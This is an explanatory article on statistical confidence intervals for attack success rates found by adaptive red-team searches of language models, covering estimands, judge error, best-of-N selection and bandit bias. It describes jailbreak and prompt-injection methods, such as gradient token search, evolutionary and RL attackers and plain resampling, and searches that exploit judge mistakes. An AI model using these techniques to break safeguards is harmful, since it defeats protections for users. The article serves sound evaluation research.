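# Confidence intervals for failure rates found by adaptive red-team search

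## What is an adaptive red-team search, and what does a confidence interval promise?

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it misbehave so that its developers or an outside evaluator can learn where it fails. People first did this by hand, and many still do. In automated red-teaming, a program, often another language model, writes the test prompts. Many of these programs search adaptively, building new prompts from the ones that have worked best so far. The usual result is an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that ended in a failure. Some rates count prompts or goals instead of attempts, which can give a different number. Some evaluators add a confidence interval, a range that expresses how far the rate might be off by chance. The standard formulas for that range assume that earlier results don't affect which observation is picked next, but an adaptive search uses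 earlier results to choose its next prompts.

The search method can change the measured result a great deal. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three optimisers built to improve prompts for harmless tasks and used them to raise a danger score, which a separate model assigned on a scale of 0 to 1. The average score of Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.09 to 0.79. Both figures are valid descriptions of the same model under different ways of picking prompts.

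### The search loop

The target model is the model under test. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether each response counts as a failure. The search keeps an attacker state θ, such as the weights of an attacking model, a pool of promising prompts, or a table of scores for different strategies. At step t, the search uses its current state θₜ₋₁ to choose a prompt Xₜ. The target responds, the judge records Yₜ = 1 for a failure and Yₜ = 0 otherwise, and the search updates its state to θₜ. The history Hₜ₋₁ consists of the starting state and all prompts and verdicts before step t.

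Randomness can come from at least two sources. The search may draw Xₜ at random, and the target usually samples its response, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and pass on the next.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive search built to test the guardrails of financial-services models. The search runs for 50 rounds. In each round, the attacker writes 12 candidate attacks for each of 4 goals. The loop scores these 48 attempts, discards near-duplicates and invalid measurements, trains the attacker on the rest, and reloads it for the next round. The state therefore changes once per round, so all 48 attempts in a round share the same state.

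Yₜ is the judge's verdict, which can be wrong. Liu and colleagues reviewed cases in which their judge, the model Opus 4.8, had wrongly credited a break of the intended policy. An interval computed from the Yₜ is therefore for the rate of recorded failures, including false ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends correcting for this with prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a small random sample that humans have also labelled. This correction does not solve the problem of adaptivity, which would remain even with a perfect judge.

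### Ways of choosing the next prompt

Resampling barely adapts. The evaluator repeatedly draws prompts from the attacker's fixed distribution for each goal and counts the goal as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the attempts on a goal as independent trials with the same chance of success, which can differ between goals. If that chance is 5 percent, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

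A mutation-and-selection search keeps a pool of prompts, alters some of them and retains the variants that do better. Rainbow Teaming, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it, arranges the pool as a grid, with one cell for each combination of features such as risk category and attack style. A language model mutates a stored prompt towards a particular cell, and the new prompt replaces the one in that cell if a judge finds the target model's response to it less safe. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) applies a search of this family to Google's Gemma models and defines the attack success rate as the fraction of stored prompts that succeed, so the rate covers only prompts that survived selection. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that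 an evolutionary method found 47 validated vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts found 12 on the same budget.

Gradient-guided token search needs access to the target's internals. It treats the prompt as a string of tokens, the word pieces a model processes, and uses the gradient of a loss to estimate which substitutions would make a failure more likely. It tests a batch of these and keeps the best, so the attacker state is just the current string. The usual example is still GCG (Zou et al., 2023). *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) contrasts GCG with methods in which a language model writes the attacks.

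A bandit algorithm divides its attempts among a few options, called arms, and learns their payoffs as it goes. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten small attackers, one per attack style, and treated each as an arm. They used two rules for choosing a style. The first picks the style with the best record 90 percent of the time and a random style otherwise. The second picks the style with the highest upper confidence bound, which favors styles that have been tried less. These bounds guide the search and are not confidence intervals for its result. With the second rule, the method succeeded on 29.8 percent of goals against GPT-4o with one prompt per goal and 93.3 percent with ten. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply the same trade-off between trying new options and reusing successful ones to a much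 larger space, the combinations of crowdsourced queries and tactics.

Reinforcement learning updates the attacking model's weights to make rewarded attacks more likely. Liu and colleagues' loop works this way. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker, also called GPT-Red, trained the same way on a far larger scale. This attacker can also adapt within a single attempt by querying the target repeatedly and revising its attack. In a test with a frozen attacker model, Wallace and colleagues found that such sequential queries broke more test cases than the same number of independent ones. They also trained the defending models alongside GPT-Red, so a success rate pooled over the training run would not describe any single target.

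### The central limit theorem and two intervals

Suppose now that there is no search. An evaluator draws n prompts independently from one fixed distribution, and each produces a failure with the same probability p. Let p̂ be the observed share of failures. The central limit theorem concerns the average Ȳ of n independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ². As n grows,

√n (Ȳ − μ) → Normal(0, σ²).

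For outcomes of 0 and 1 the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so p̂ is roughly normal around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. A normal variable lies within z = 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95 percent of the time. The Wald interval puts the estimate p̂ in place of the unknown p in the variance:

p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ).

The Wilson interval avoids that substitution. It collects every value of p for which the observed p̂ would lie within z standard deviations, using the standard deviation that belongs to that p. Solving the resulting quadratic gives

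[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For 30 failures in 100 independent prompts, the Wald standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.046, and the interval runs from 0.210 to 0.390. The Wilson interval is nearly the same, from 0.219 to 0.396. With no failures in 100, however, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point zero, as if the evaluator had proved the model safe, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.037. Evaluators of a well-defended model will often see few or no failures.

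### Coverage

A 95 percent confidence interval promises that if many evaluators repeated the whole study, each with fresh data, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the estimand, the exact quantity the interval is for. This share, called the coverage, is a property of the procedure. It does not mean that p has a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.210 and 0.390, because in this framework p is fixed and that particular interval either contains it or doesn't. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) distinguishes two main ways coverage can fall short: the intervals may be too narrow, or they may be centered around the wrong value. More data of the same kind can fix the first problem without fixing the second.

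Even with independent prompts, a confidence interval can contain the true rate less often than promised. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave early guidance for language models, recommending that standard errors be computed from the central limit theorem and printed beside every score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that this method is unreliable below a few hundred data points. They simulated evaluations with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time at n = 100. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since the benchmarks on which Miller computed real standard errors have thousands of questions. Arawjo's simulations include more rates close to 0 and 1, and the shortfall in coverage is larger. They also include the bootstrap,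 which builds an interval by resampling the observed data.

| Coverage of nominal 95% intervals (Arawjo) | n = 15 | n = 30 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Bootstrap | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Wilson | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the true failure rate is 2 percent, fifteen prompts produce no failures with probability 0.98¹⁵, or about 74 percent. The Wald interval then contains only zero, so it misses the true rate. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for proportions, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval. But Arawjo cites a count in which only 16 percent of over 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

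### Where the assumptions enter

The Wilson interval corrects the Wald interval's calculation for small samples, but it still assumes that the trials are independent and have the same distribution. The expected value of p̂ is the average of the n failure probabilities, even if the trials depend on one another. That average is the failure probability p of every trial only if the trials have the same distribution. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair, and independence makes those covariances zero. A common distribution then makes every variance p(1 − p), so p̂ alone is enough to estimate the interval's width. The classical proof that the average is close to normal uses both assumptions, though other versions of the central limit theorem require weaker ones.

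Treating related scores as independent can make a confidence interval much too narrow. Miller shows this with DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage. Scores on the same passage tend to rise and fall together. When Miller added the covariances within passages, the standard error for an Anthropic model went from 0.44 to 1.34, so the interval that ignored them had been a third of its proper width. The correction works because the passages are known groups that are independent of one another. An adaptive search has no such groups, since every attempt can depend on all the earlier ones.

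The common distribution also involves a choice of estimand, and a search has more candidates than a benchmark does. For benchmarks, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same scores give a textbook interval that is valid for the wider population but wider than necessary for the fixed set. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting evaluations, accordingly includes questions about which estimators of uncertainty the evaluator used and what assumptions they rely on.

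### Errors with no predictable direction

In a search the prompt at step t depends on earlier verdicts, so the failure probability moves and the outcomes need not be independent. Something weaker survives. Let

pₜ = P(Yₜ = 1 | Hₜ₋₁)

be the probability of a failure at step t given the history, averaged over the search's random choice of prompt and the target's random response. The error Dₜ = Yₜ − pₜ equals 1 − pₜ with probability pₜ, and −pₜ with probability 1 − pₜ. Its expected value given the history is pₜ(1 − pₜ) − (1 − pₜ)pₜ = 0. An error with this property, an expected value of zero given everything observed before it, is a martingale difference.

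The term comes from gambling. A gambler may change tables after every hand, for any reason, and if every table is fair, the expected winnings stay at zero. Similarly, suppose a search starts with a style that makes the target fail 10 percent of the time and, after a hit, moves to one that makes it fail 60 percent of the time. The next error is then +0.4 with probability 0.6 or −0.6 with probability 0.4, which still averages zero. But if someone drops attempts after seeing the verdicts, as when an archive keeps only survivors, the remaining errors no longer average zero.

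Martingale differences are also uncorrelated, as independent errors are. For an earlier step s, the error Dₛ is already part of the history by step t, so the expected value of DₛDₜ is zero. The outcomes Yₜ can still be correlated, because pₜ depends on the past. So the average of the Yₜ varies around the average of the pₜ, which nobody observes directly and which can differ from one run of the same search to the next.

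## Which failure rate is the interval about?

An evaluator might want an interval for any of at least five failure rates in an adaptive search, and the average of the pₜ is one of them. A reader who sees "attack success rate 40 percent, plus or minus 5" usually can't tell which one the evaluator meant.

### Five rates

Let f(x) be the probability that the judge records a failure when the target receives prompt x. An attacker state θ produces prompts from some distribution, and its failure probability g(θ) is the average of f over that distribution. At step t the search uses state θₜ₋₁, so the failure probability at that step is pₜ = g(θₜ₋₁).

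The ordinary-use rate is the average of f over a fixed distribution Q of normal prompts:

p_use = Σₓ Q(x) f(x).

This is the rate that matters to someone asking how often customers will run into a failure. The search appears nowhere in the formula.

The path-average rate is the mean of the failure probabilities at the T steps that one particular search took:

p_path = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T.

Of the five, it lies closest to what an evaluator gets by counting hits and dividing by attempts.

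The limiting rate is p_lim = g(θ*), where θ* is the state to which the search converges. If the search never converges, this rate doesn't exist. If it can converge to several states, the rate depends on which one the run reached.

The worst-case rate is the highest failure probability among all the prompts that the rules of the test allow:

p_max = maxₓ f(x).

A search can only raise a lower bound on p_max. Finding a prompt that fails 60 percent of the time proves that p_max is at least 0.6, but a worse prompt may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

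The run-level rate is the chance that a complete new run, with a budget of B attempts, succeeds on a goal:

r_B = P(Yₜ = 1 for at least one t ≤ B).

With many goals, the evaluator averages r_B over them. Its unit is a run, while the unit of the other four is an attempt.

The search from the gambling example shows how far apart these rates can be. It opens with style B, which produces failures 10 percent of the time, and switches after its first hit to style C, which produces them 60 percent of the time. We assume it then stays with C. We also include plain requests (A), which produce failures once in a thousand attempts, and a style D, which produces them 80 percent of the time but which this search cannot reach. Normal users send 98.5 percent A, 1 percent B, 0.5 percent C and no D. The search has a budget of 20 attempts, and in this run its first hit comes at step 8.

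| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-use | 0.985 × 0.001 + 0.010 × 0.10 + 0.005 × 0.60 | 0.005 |
| Path-average, this run | (8 × 0.10 + 12 × 0.60) / 20 | 0.40 |
| Limiting | style C | 0.60 |
| Worst-case | style D | 0.80 |
| Run-level, 20 attempts | 1 − 0.90²⁰ | 0.88 |

The largest rate is about 175 times the smallest, even though the target and judge are the same. The run-level rate is higher than the worst-case rate because the attacker gets twenty chances instead of one. The path average would have been 0.575 if the first hit had come at step 1, and it is 0.10 in the 12 percent of runs with no hit. Its mean over many runs is 0.38.

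Suppose this run recorded 8 hits in 20 attempts. The Wilson interval is 0.22 to 0.61, which includes the path average, barely includes the limiting rate, and excludes the other three rates. A longer run would narrow the interval around 0.60 but would not bring it closer to those three.

### When are two attack success rates comparable?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare different estimands. They liken this to calling a new drug better because more of its patients were alive after two years than patients on the old drug were after three, which would be a mistake however large the trial. They say two attack success rates should be compared only if it makes sense to compare their estimands and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. To define the estimand,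 an evaluator has to state what counts as a success, which distribution the goals come from, and the conditions of the attack, such as its budget and its access to the target. A confidence interval helps with neither requirement, since it only describes sampling variation.

In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues attacked the open model Llama 2 13B Chat by varying the settings that control how it samples words. They reported 89 percent success for this method and 31 percent for the token search GCG. But for their own method they drew 392 responses per goal, 8 under each of 49 settings. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and they counted the goal as broken if the judge agreed that this response succeeded. For GCG, they drew one response per goal, using the string the search had reached after 500 steps. If a goal has a 1 percent chance of success per response, at least one of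 392 responses succeeds 98 percent of the time. So the 89 percent is close to a run-level rate, while the 31 percent is a per-attempt rate at the state where the search stopped.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 responses to each of the 100 prompts under every setting. On the 13B model, a single response succeeded about 20 percent of the time under every setting except the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above, and even a small chance per try can make at least one success likely over 49 tries. For example, if two goals in ten always succeed and the rest never do, the per-attempt rate and the run-level rate are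 both 20 percent. If all ten succeed 20 percent of the time, the per-attempt rate is still 20 percent, but the run-level rate is practically 100 percent.

A simple baseline for any attack method is to send the plain request repeatedly. On Llama 2 7B Chat, with 160 prompts and 50 responses to each at a high temperature, Chouldechova and colleagues succeeded on 83 percent of the prompts this way. The large comparison study that supplied those prompts had reported 31 percent for a single plain request and 88 percent, plus or minus 4, for the best of its 17 attack methods on this model, also with about 50 attempts. Most of the gap between 31 and 88 percent may therefore come from the number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so by Chouldechova and colleagues' own standard, 83 and 88 percent are not strictly comparable. Llama 2 is also an old model, and resampling may achieve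 much less against a current one. But the baseline is easy to run, and an attack that can't beat it with the same number of attempts adds nothing to resampling.

They also distinguish attacks tested on new prompts from attacks tested on the prompts used to build them. If an evaluator tries many templates on one set of prompts and reports the best score on that same set, the estimand is the expected value of a maximum, which grows with the number of templates tried.

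None of this applies to red-teaming that only looks for examples, since a single harmful response proves that the target can produce one. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt such work. Their requirements apply when someone computes a rate from the examples and compares it with another rate.

### The judge also steers

In an adaptive search, the judge's verdicts both score the results and decide where the search goes next. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest data on this. It uses a bandit search whose arms are 12 categories of risk. For each category with n tests and k failures so far, the program draws a random number from a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and it often tests next in the category with the highest draw. Rarely tested categories can still be chosen because their draws vary widely. An attacking model, which is shown the judge's earlier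 reasons, then writes the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested one target, Kimi K2.6, using each of seven models as attacker and as judge. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, the final failure rate was 27.7 percent when Claude Opus 4.8 judged and 77.0 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did. The rates with the other five judges fell in between. Each judge steered a separate search, so the spread doesn't measure how much the judges disagree about the same responses.

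As a control, all seven judges scored Kimi's responses to one fixed set of prompts. They recorded failure rates between 0 and 5.5 percent, and Claude and Gemini, which were at opposite ends in the adaptive runs, both recorded 4.1 percent. Most of the 49-point gap therefore probably arose because the searches explored different prompts. The control doesn't prove this, because the fixed prompts produced only a handful of failures and so left the judges little to disagree about. They might have disagreed far more on the harder cases that the searches found. Each pairing also ran only once, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

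Between 225 and 285 cases, none of the seven cumulative rates moved by more than 1.5 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of stability. That is a fair description of each run's own path average, but an evaluator can't infer from it where a second run with the same judge would level off. The textbook interval at 285 cases is about plus or minus 5 percentage points, a small fraction of the spread between judges.

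Zhang and colleagues say that their search's failure rates, and the share of effort it devotes to each category, do not estimate how common failures are in real deployment, because the search deliberately concentrates on weaknesses that yield failures. They also say that they computed no confidence intervals and that the gaps they report are descriptive.

Changing the judge can greatly change the measured failure rate even when the prompts and responses are fixed. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model judge with the default judges in Garak, an open-source program that sends models a large stock of known attacks. Garak's default judges are mostly keyword and pattern rules. The two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. Reported rates could shift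 by up to 33 percent in either direction depending on the judge. The judges in Zhang and colleagues' control nearly agreed, but they were seven language models using the same scoring guide, which makes agreement easier to achieve.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

So far every rate has counted the judge's verdicts. Now let p be the rate of true failures, as a careful expert applying the written policy would decide them. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of true failures that it records. Its false-positive rate u is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly records as failures. The judge then records failures at the rate

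a = p·s + (1 − p)·u.

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (a − u) / (s − u).

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 independent prompts were recorded as failures. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.25. Applying the same formula to the ends of the Wilson interval, 0.219 and 0.396, gives a corrected interval of 0.149 to 0.370. This interval is wider because the correction divides its width by 0.80, but it is still too narrow if the sensitivity and false-positive rate are estimates from a small labelled sample.

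The correction matters most for well-defended models. If the same judge records failures on 11 percent of responses, the true rate is about 1 percent, and nearly all the responses it flagged are false positives. If it records 8 percent, the formula gives a negative number. A negative estimate can occur by chance or because the assumed false-positive rate is wrong for these prompts.

Judges also err at different rates on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two targets that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. If the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate are 0.90 and 0.30 on one target and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, it records failure rates of 60 percent and 46 percent, and the second target looks safer. They also cite a published case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models.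 With a rule-based judge, one attack's measured success rate was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64 percent and 36 percent.

### Why a search collects the judge's mistakes

The correction assumes that s and u, measured on some labelled sample, also hold for the prompts under test. An adaptive search undermines this assumption because it maximises the judge's score. A prompt can score highly either by making the target fail or by producing a harmless response that the judge misclassifies. The search can't distinguish these cases, so it selects for both.

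Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate prompts make the target truly fail. The judge flags 18 of those 20, a sensitivity of 0.90, and wrongly flags 20 of the 980 harmless cases, a false-positive rate of about 2 percent. A search that runs until it holds only flagged prompts ends up with these 38 and records a success rate of 100 percent, but the true rate is 18 in 38, or 47 percent. Among the harmless responses that the search kept, the judge's false-positive rate is 100 percent, because the search kept only responses that the judge had flagged. An evaluator who corrects for judge error using the rates from the full pool gets (1 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.11, which is an impossible failure rate of 111 percent.

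This assumes that the mistakes are systematic, meaning the judge misreads the same response every time. If the mistakes were random, a search that kept prompts after a single failure verdict would still collect them, but scoring the responses again would expose most of them. Rescoring with the same judge would not expose systematic mistakes. For those, someone has to label a random sample of the responses that the search itself produced and estimate s and u from it.

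There is some evidence that judges' errors depend on the attack method in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work in which certain hallucinated responses trigger false alarms from common judges, and they suspect that attacks built from strings of nonsense text produce more of these responses. Huang and colleagues had to filter out responses consisting entirely of placeholder symbols because their judge flagged them. The bad credits that Liu and colleagues found in their financial-services loop are errors of the same kind.

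It is less clear how often a search is badly misled, but one audit is fairly reassuring. Zhang and colleagues had six other models review all 282 cases from a run in which Kimi was the attacker, target and judge. The reviewers agreed with Kimi's pass-or-fail verdicts 98.9 percent of the time. The run's recorded failure rate was 17.5 percent, so even if every disagreement had concerned a recorded failure, the reviewers would have rejected only about 6 percent of the failure verdicts. But the reviewers may make the same mistakes as Kimi, since they are also language models, and no human labelled the cases.

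### What developers report

Developers' reports from the second half of 2026 mix several of these rates, sometimes on one page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has four kinds of robustness result.

OpenAI reports refusal rates for Astra and earlier GPT models on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Attacker models wrote those prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the intervals apply to prompts of that kind, and OpenAI warns that the earlier models' lower scores don't represent real traffic. Part of any gap between Astra and the earlier models also comes from how OpenAI picked the prompts, because it chose attacks that worked on models like the earlier ones and that have to transfer to work on Astra. Half of the prompts in each evaluation came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which guards against a different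 problem, that Astra might have learned one attacker's habits.

OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate" against adaptive attackers that converse with the model over several turns and adjust to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so in the terms used here the measure is one minus the run-level rate. Measuring the actual worst-case rate would require the strongest attack that the rules allow, which no finite set of attackers is guaranteed to find.

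For indirect prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or document try to redirect an agent, the card averages success over the defender's queries. Astra resisted the injection in 99.79 percent of them, up from 96.23 percent. This is a per-attempt rate over whatever prompts the attacker tried, so it resembles a path average. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 from October, gives OpenAI's indirect injection scores for two further models, 97.13 percent for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80 percent for GPT-6 Luna. It also describes multi-turn results, which OpenAI again reported by attack budget.

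The last result comes from the security company Gray Swan, which tested Astra with 1,810 curated injection attacks. It estimated an 8.5 percent chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is also a run-level rate, but the attacks were replayed from contests held earlier in the year, and an attacker who could adapt to Astra might do better. OpenAI's text gives no interval for either the 99.79 percent or the 8.5 percent figure.

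In Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the failure rate depends heavily on whether it is measured over one attempt or many. According to VentureBeat, injection attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface, with safeguards off, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so the chance must differ between scenarios or the attempts must depend on one another.

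## Why does the ordinary interval fail when a search chooses the prompts?

An ordinary interval can fail in an adaptive search for four reasons. The evaluator may report the best of many prompts, the search may try a strategy more often after early lucky results, separate runs may settle on different kinds of prompt, and the evaluator may stop when the result looks good. All four can occur in a single red-team study, but they don't all push the result in the same direction, and testing more prompts doesn't fix all of them.

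### Reporting the best of many prompts

Suppose a search produces 200 prompts, and each of them makes the target fail with probability 0.10. The evaluator tries every prompt 20 times and reports the one with the most failures. For any one prompt, the number of failures X has a binomial distribution, so

P(X ≤ 4) = Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.9568.

If 200 prompts each have a true failure rate of 0.10 and are each run 20 times, a given prompt produces five or more failures with probability 0.043. If the trials are independent, at least one prompt does so with probability 1 − 0.9568²⁰⁰, or about 0.99985. The Wilson interval for 5 failures in 20 lies entirely above the true rate, and the intervals for higher counts lie further above it.

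| Failures of the best prompt, out of 20 | Chance | Reported rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 25% | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 6 | 52% | 30% | 0.15 to 0.52 |
| 7 | 30% | 35% | 0.18 to 0.57 |
| 8 or more | 8% | 40% or more | 0.22 to 0.61, or higher |

On average the winner scores 6.4 out of 20, so the evaluator reports a failure rate of about 32 percent for a prompt whose true rate is 10 percent. The Wilson interval works well for a prompt chosen in advance, because it contains 0.10 whenever X is at most 4, which happens 95.7 percent of the time. For the winner, it contains 0.10 only about 0.015 percent of the time.

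More trials per prompt reduce the exaggeration but don't restore the coverage, because the interval narrows just as fast. With thousands of trials per prompt, the 200 scores are close to normal, and the winner's interval contains the true rate only if no score is more than 1.96 standard errors above that rate. The probability of that is 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of candidates. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) note in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the largest of K standard normal draws grows only like √(2 log K), so a hundred times as many candidates would increase the exaggeration by less than half.

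In a real search, some prompts cause failures more often than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose ten of the 200 prompts have a true failure rate of 40 percent and the rest still have a rate of 10 percent. The winner will almost always be one of the ten, but its measured rate will average about 57 percent, well above its true rate of 40 percent.

An evaluator could account for the selection by making the intervals wide enough that, with 95 percent probability, all 200 contain their true failure rates. If the evaluator divides the 5 percent error allowance equally among the prompts and uses exact binomial probabilities, 6 failures in 20 trials give an interval from about 0.04 to 0.72. This interval is valid but nearly useless, and running fresh trials of the selected prompt would usually solve the problem with fewer resources.

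### Letting early results decide the sample size

Success rates from a bandit search can be biased even when a report gives the rate for every attack style and doesn't single out a winner. This happens because early luck affects how often the search tries each style.

A search might try a style that makes the target fail half the time, and try it a second time only if the first attempt was a hit. Half the time the first attempt misses and the recorded rate stays at 0. Otherwise the second attempt leaves the rate at 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages 0.75. The expected recorded rate is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5. The estimate is too low because the search drops the style after a miss, so the low average stands, but keeps trying after a hit, which pulls the high average back towards the true rate.

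Shin and colleagues give a general formula. Let Nₖ be the number of attempts with style k, Sₖ the number of hits, μₖ the true rate and μ̂ₖ = Sₖ/Nₖ the recorded rate. The errors are martingale differences, so the expected number of hits is what it should be: E[Sₖ] = μₖ E[Nₖ]. Replacing Sₖ by μ̂ₖNₖ and rearranging gives

E[μ̂ₖ] − μₖ = −Cov(μ̂ₖ, Nₖ) / E[Nₖ].

In the example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of attempts is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. The bias comes entirely from dividing by a sample size that depends on the results. The run's overall success rate does not have this bias if the evaluator fixes the total number of attempts in advance, because the divisor is then constant. On average, the overall rate then equals the path-average rate.

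The covariance is positive, and the bias therefore negative, for any rule that never responds to a better result from a style by trying that style less. Shin and colleagues prove that this is true of the most common bandit rules, including both rules that Red-Bandit used to choose among its ten attackers and Thompson sampling, the method of random draws on which CART based its choice of risk category. For a style picked in advance and a fixed number of attempts, the success rate measured under these rules is too low on average, which is more dangerous in safety testing than a rate that is too high.

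The recorded rate may still approach the true rate in a long run, and *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) derives sufficient conditions for this. But the ordinary interval also requires the error in the recorded rate, divided by its standard error, to be close to normally distributed.

### When is a style's average close to normal?

In 1982 Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei found a condition that guarantees this, now called stability. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, state it as follows for bandits. After T attempts, let Nₐ,ₜ with t = T be the number that used arm a. The algorithm is stable if, for every arm, there is a non-random number n*ₐ,ₜ such that

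Nₐ,ₜ / n*ₐ,ₜ → 1 in probability, and n*ₐ,ₜ → ∞.

The ordinary interval for each arm has the right coverage in the limit if someone who knew all the true rates could predict each arm's sample size before the run, with a relative error that shrinks to zero as the run grows. Each sample size is then practically a constant, so a central limit theorem for martingale differences applies. The sample sizes may still differ greatly between arms.

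Thompson sampling can violate this condition when two arms are equally good. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, simulated 10,000 runs of 10,000 attempts each, with two arms and normally distributed rewards. When one arm was better by one standard deviation, the number of attempts on each arm stayed close to its predicted value. When the arms were equal, the first arm's share of the attempts was spread roughly uniformly between 0 and 1 across runs. Ordinary intervals then contained the true means too rarely.

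Yan and Zhong explain why the split never settles. Let Wₐ be the error in arm a's average, measured in standard errors. With two equal arms and a noise variance of 1, Thompson sampling picks the first arm at the next step with probability

Φ( √(N₂/t) W₁ − √(N₁/t) W₂ ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. An average converges to its true value as data accumulate, but its error in standard errors does not shrink. Luck therefore keeps steering the search however long it runs. The same W₁ that steers the search is also the quantity that the ordinary interval assumes to be standard normal.

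Many searches update only after a whole batch of attempts. In *Inference for Batched Bandits*, Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) studied this case with two arms. They proved that if the arms are equal, the ordinary estimate of the difference between them does not approach a normal distribution even as the batches grow without limit. The first batch leaves a small random gap between the two averages. Larger batches shrink that gap, but they also make the algorithm respond to smaller gaps, so the split of the second batch between the arms remains random.

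One simulation illustrated the distortion with 25 batches of 100 attempts and equal arms. The next used unequal arms and Thompson sampling, with each arm's selection probability held between 5 and 95 percent. Ordinary 95 percent intervals still had less than 95 percent coverage when the difference between the arms was small compared with the noise. In a further test, with batches of 25 and 100,000 simulated experiments per setting, the ordinary test found a difference between equal arms more often than its nominal 5 percent.

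Exact ties between attack styles are rare in practice, but near ties cause the same trouble and are quite likely in a red-team search with ten or more styles. For any batch size, the normal approximation is poor at some non-zero difference in success rates. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) explains that if an interval is valid in the limit for each fixed difference but not for all differences at once, then at every sample size its coverage is below 95 percent by at least a fixed amount for some possible difference. So an evaluator can't rely on a long run alone to get 95 percent coverage.

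Their remedy for batches is to compute the difference between the arms separately in each batch, standardise it with that batch's own counts, and then combine the results. With T batches of n attempts, n₀ and n₁ of them on the two arms in batch t, and noise variance σ², the test statistic for a difference c is

(1/√T) Σₜ √( n₀n₁ / (nσ²) ) (Δ̂ₜ − c).

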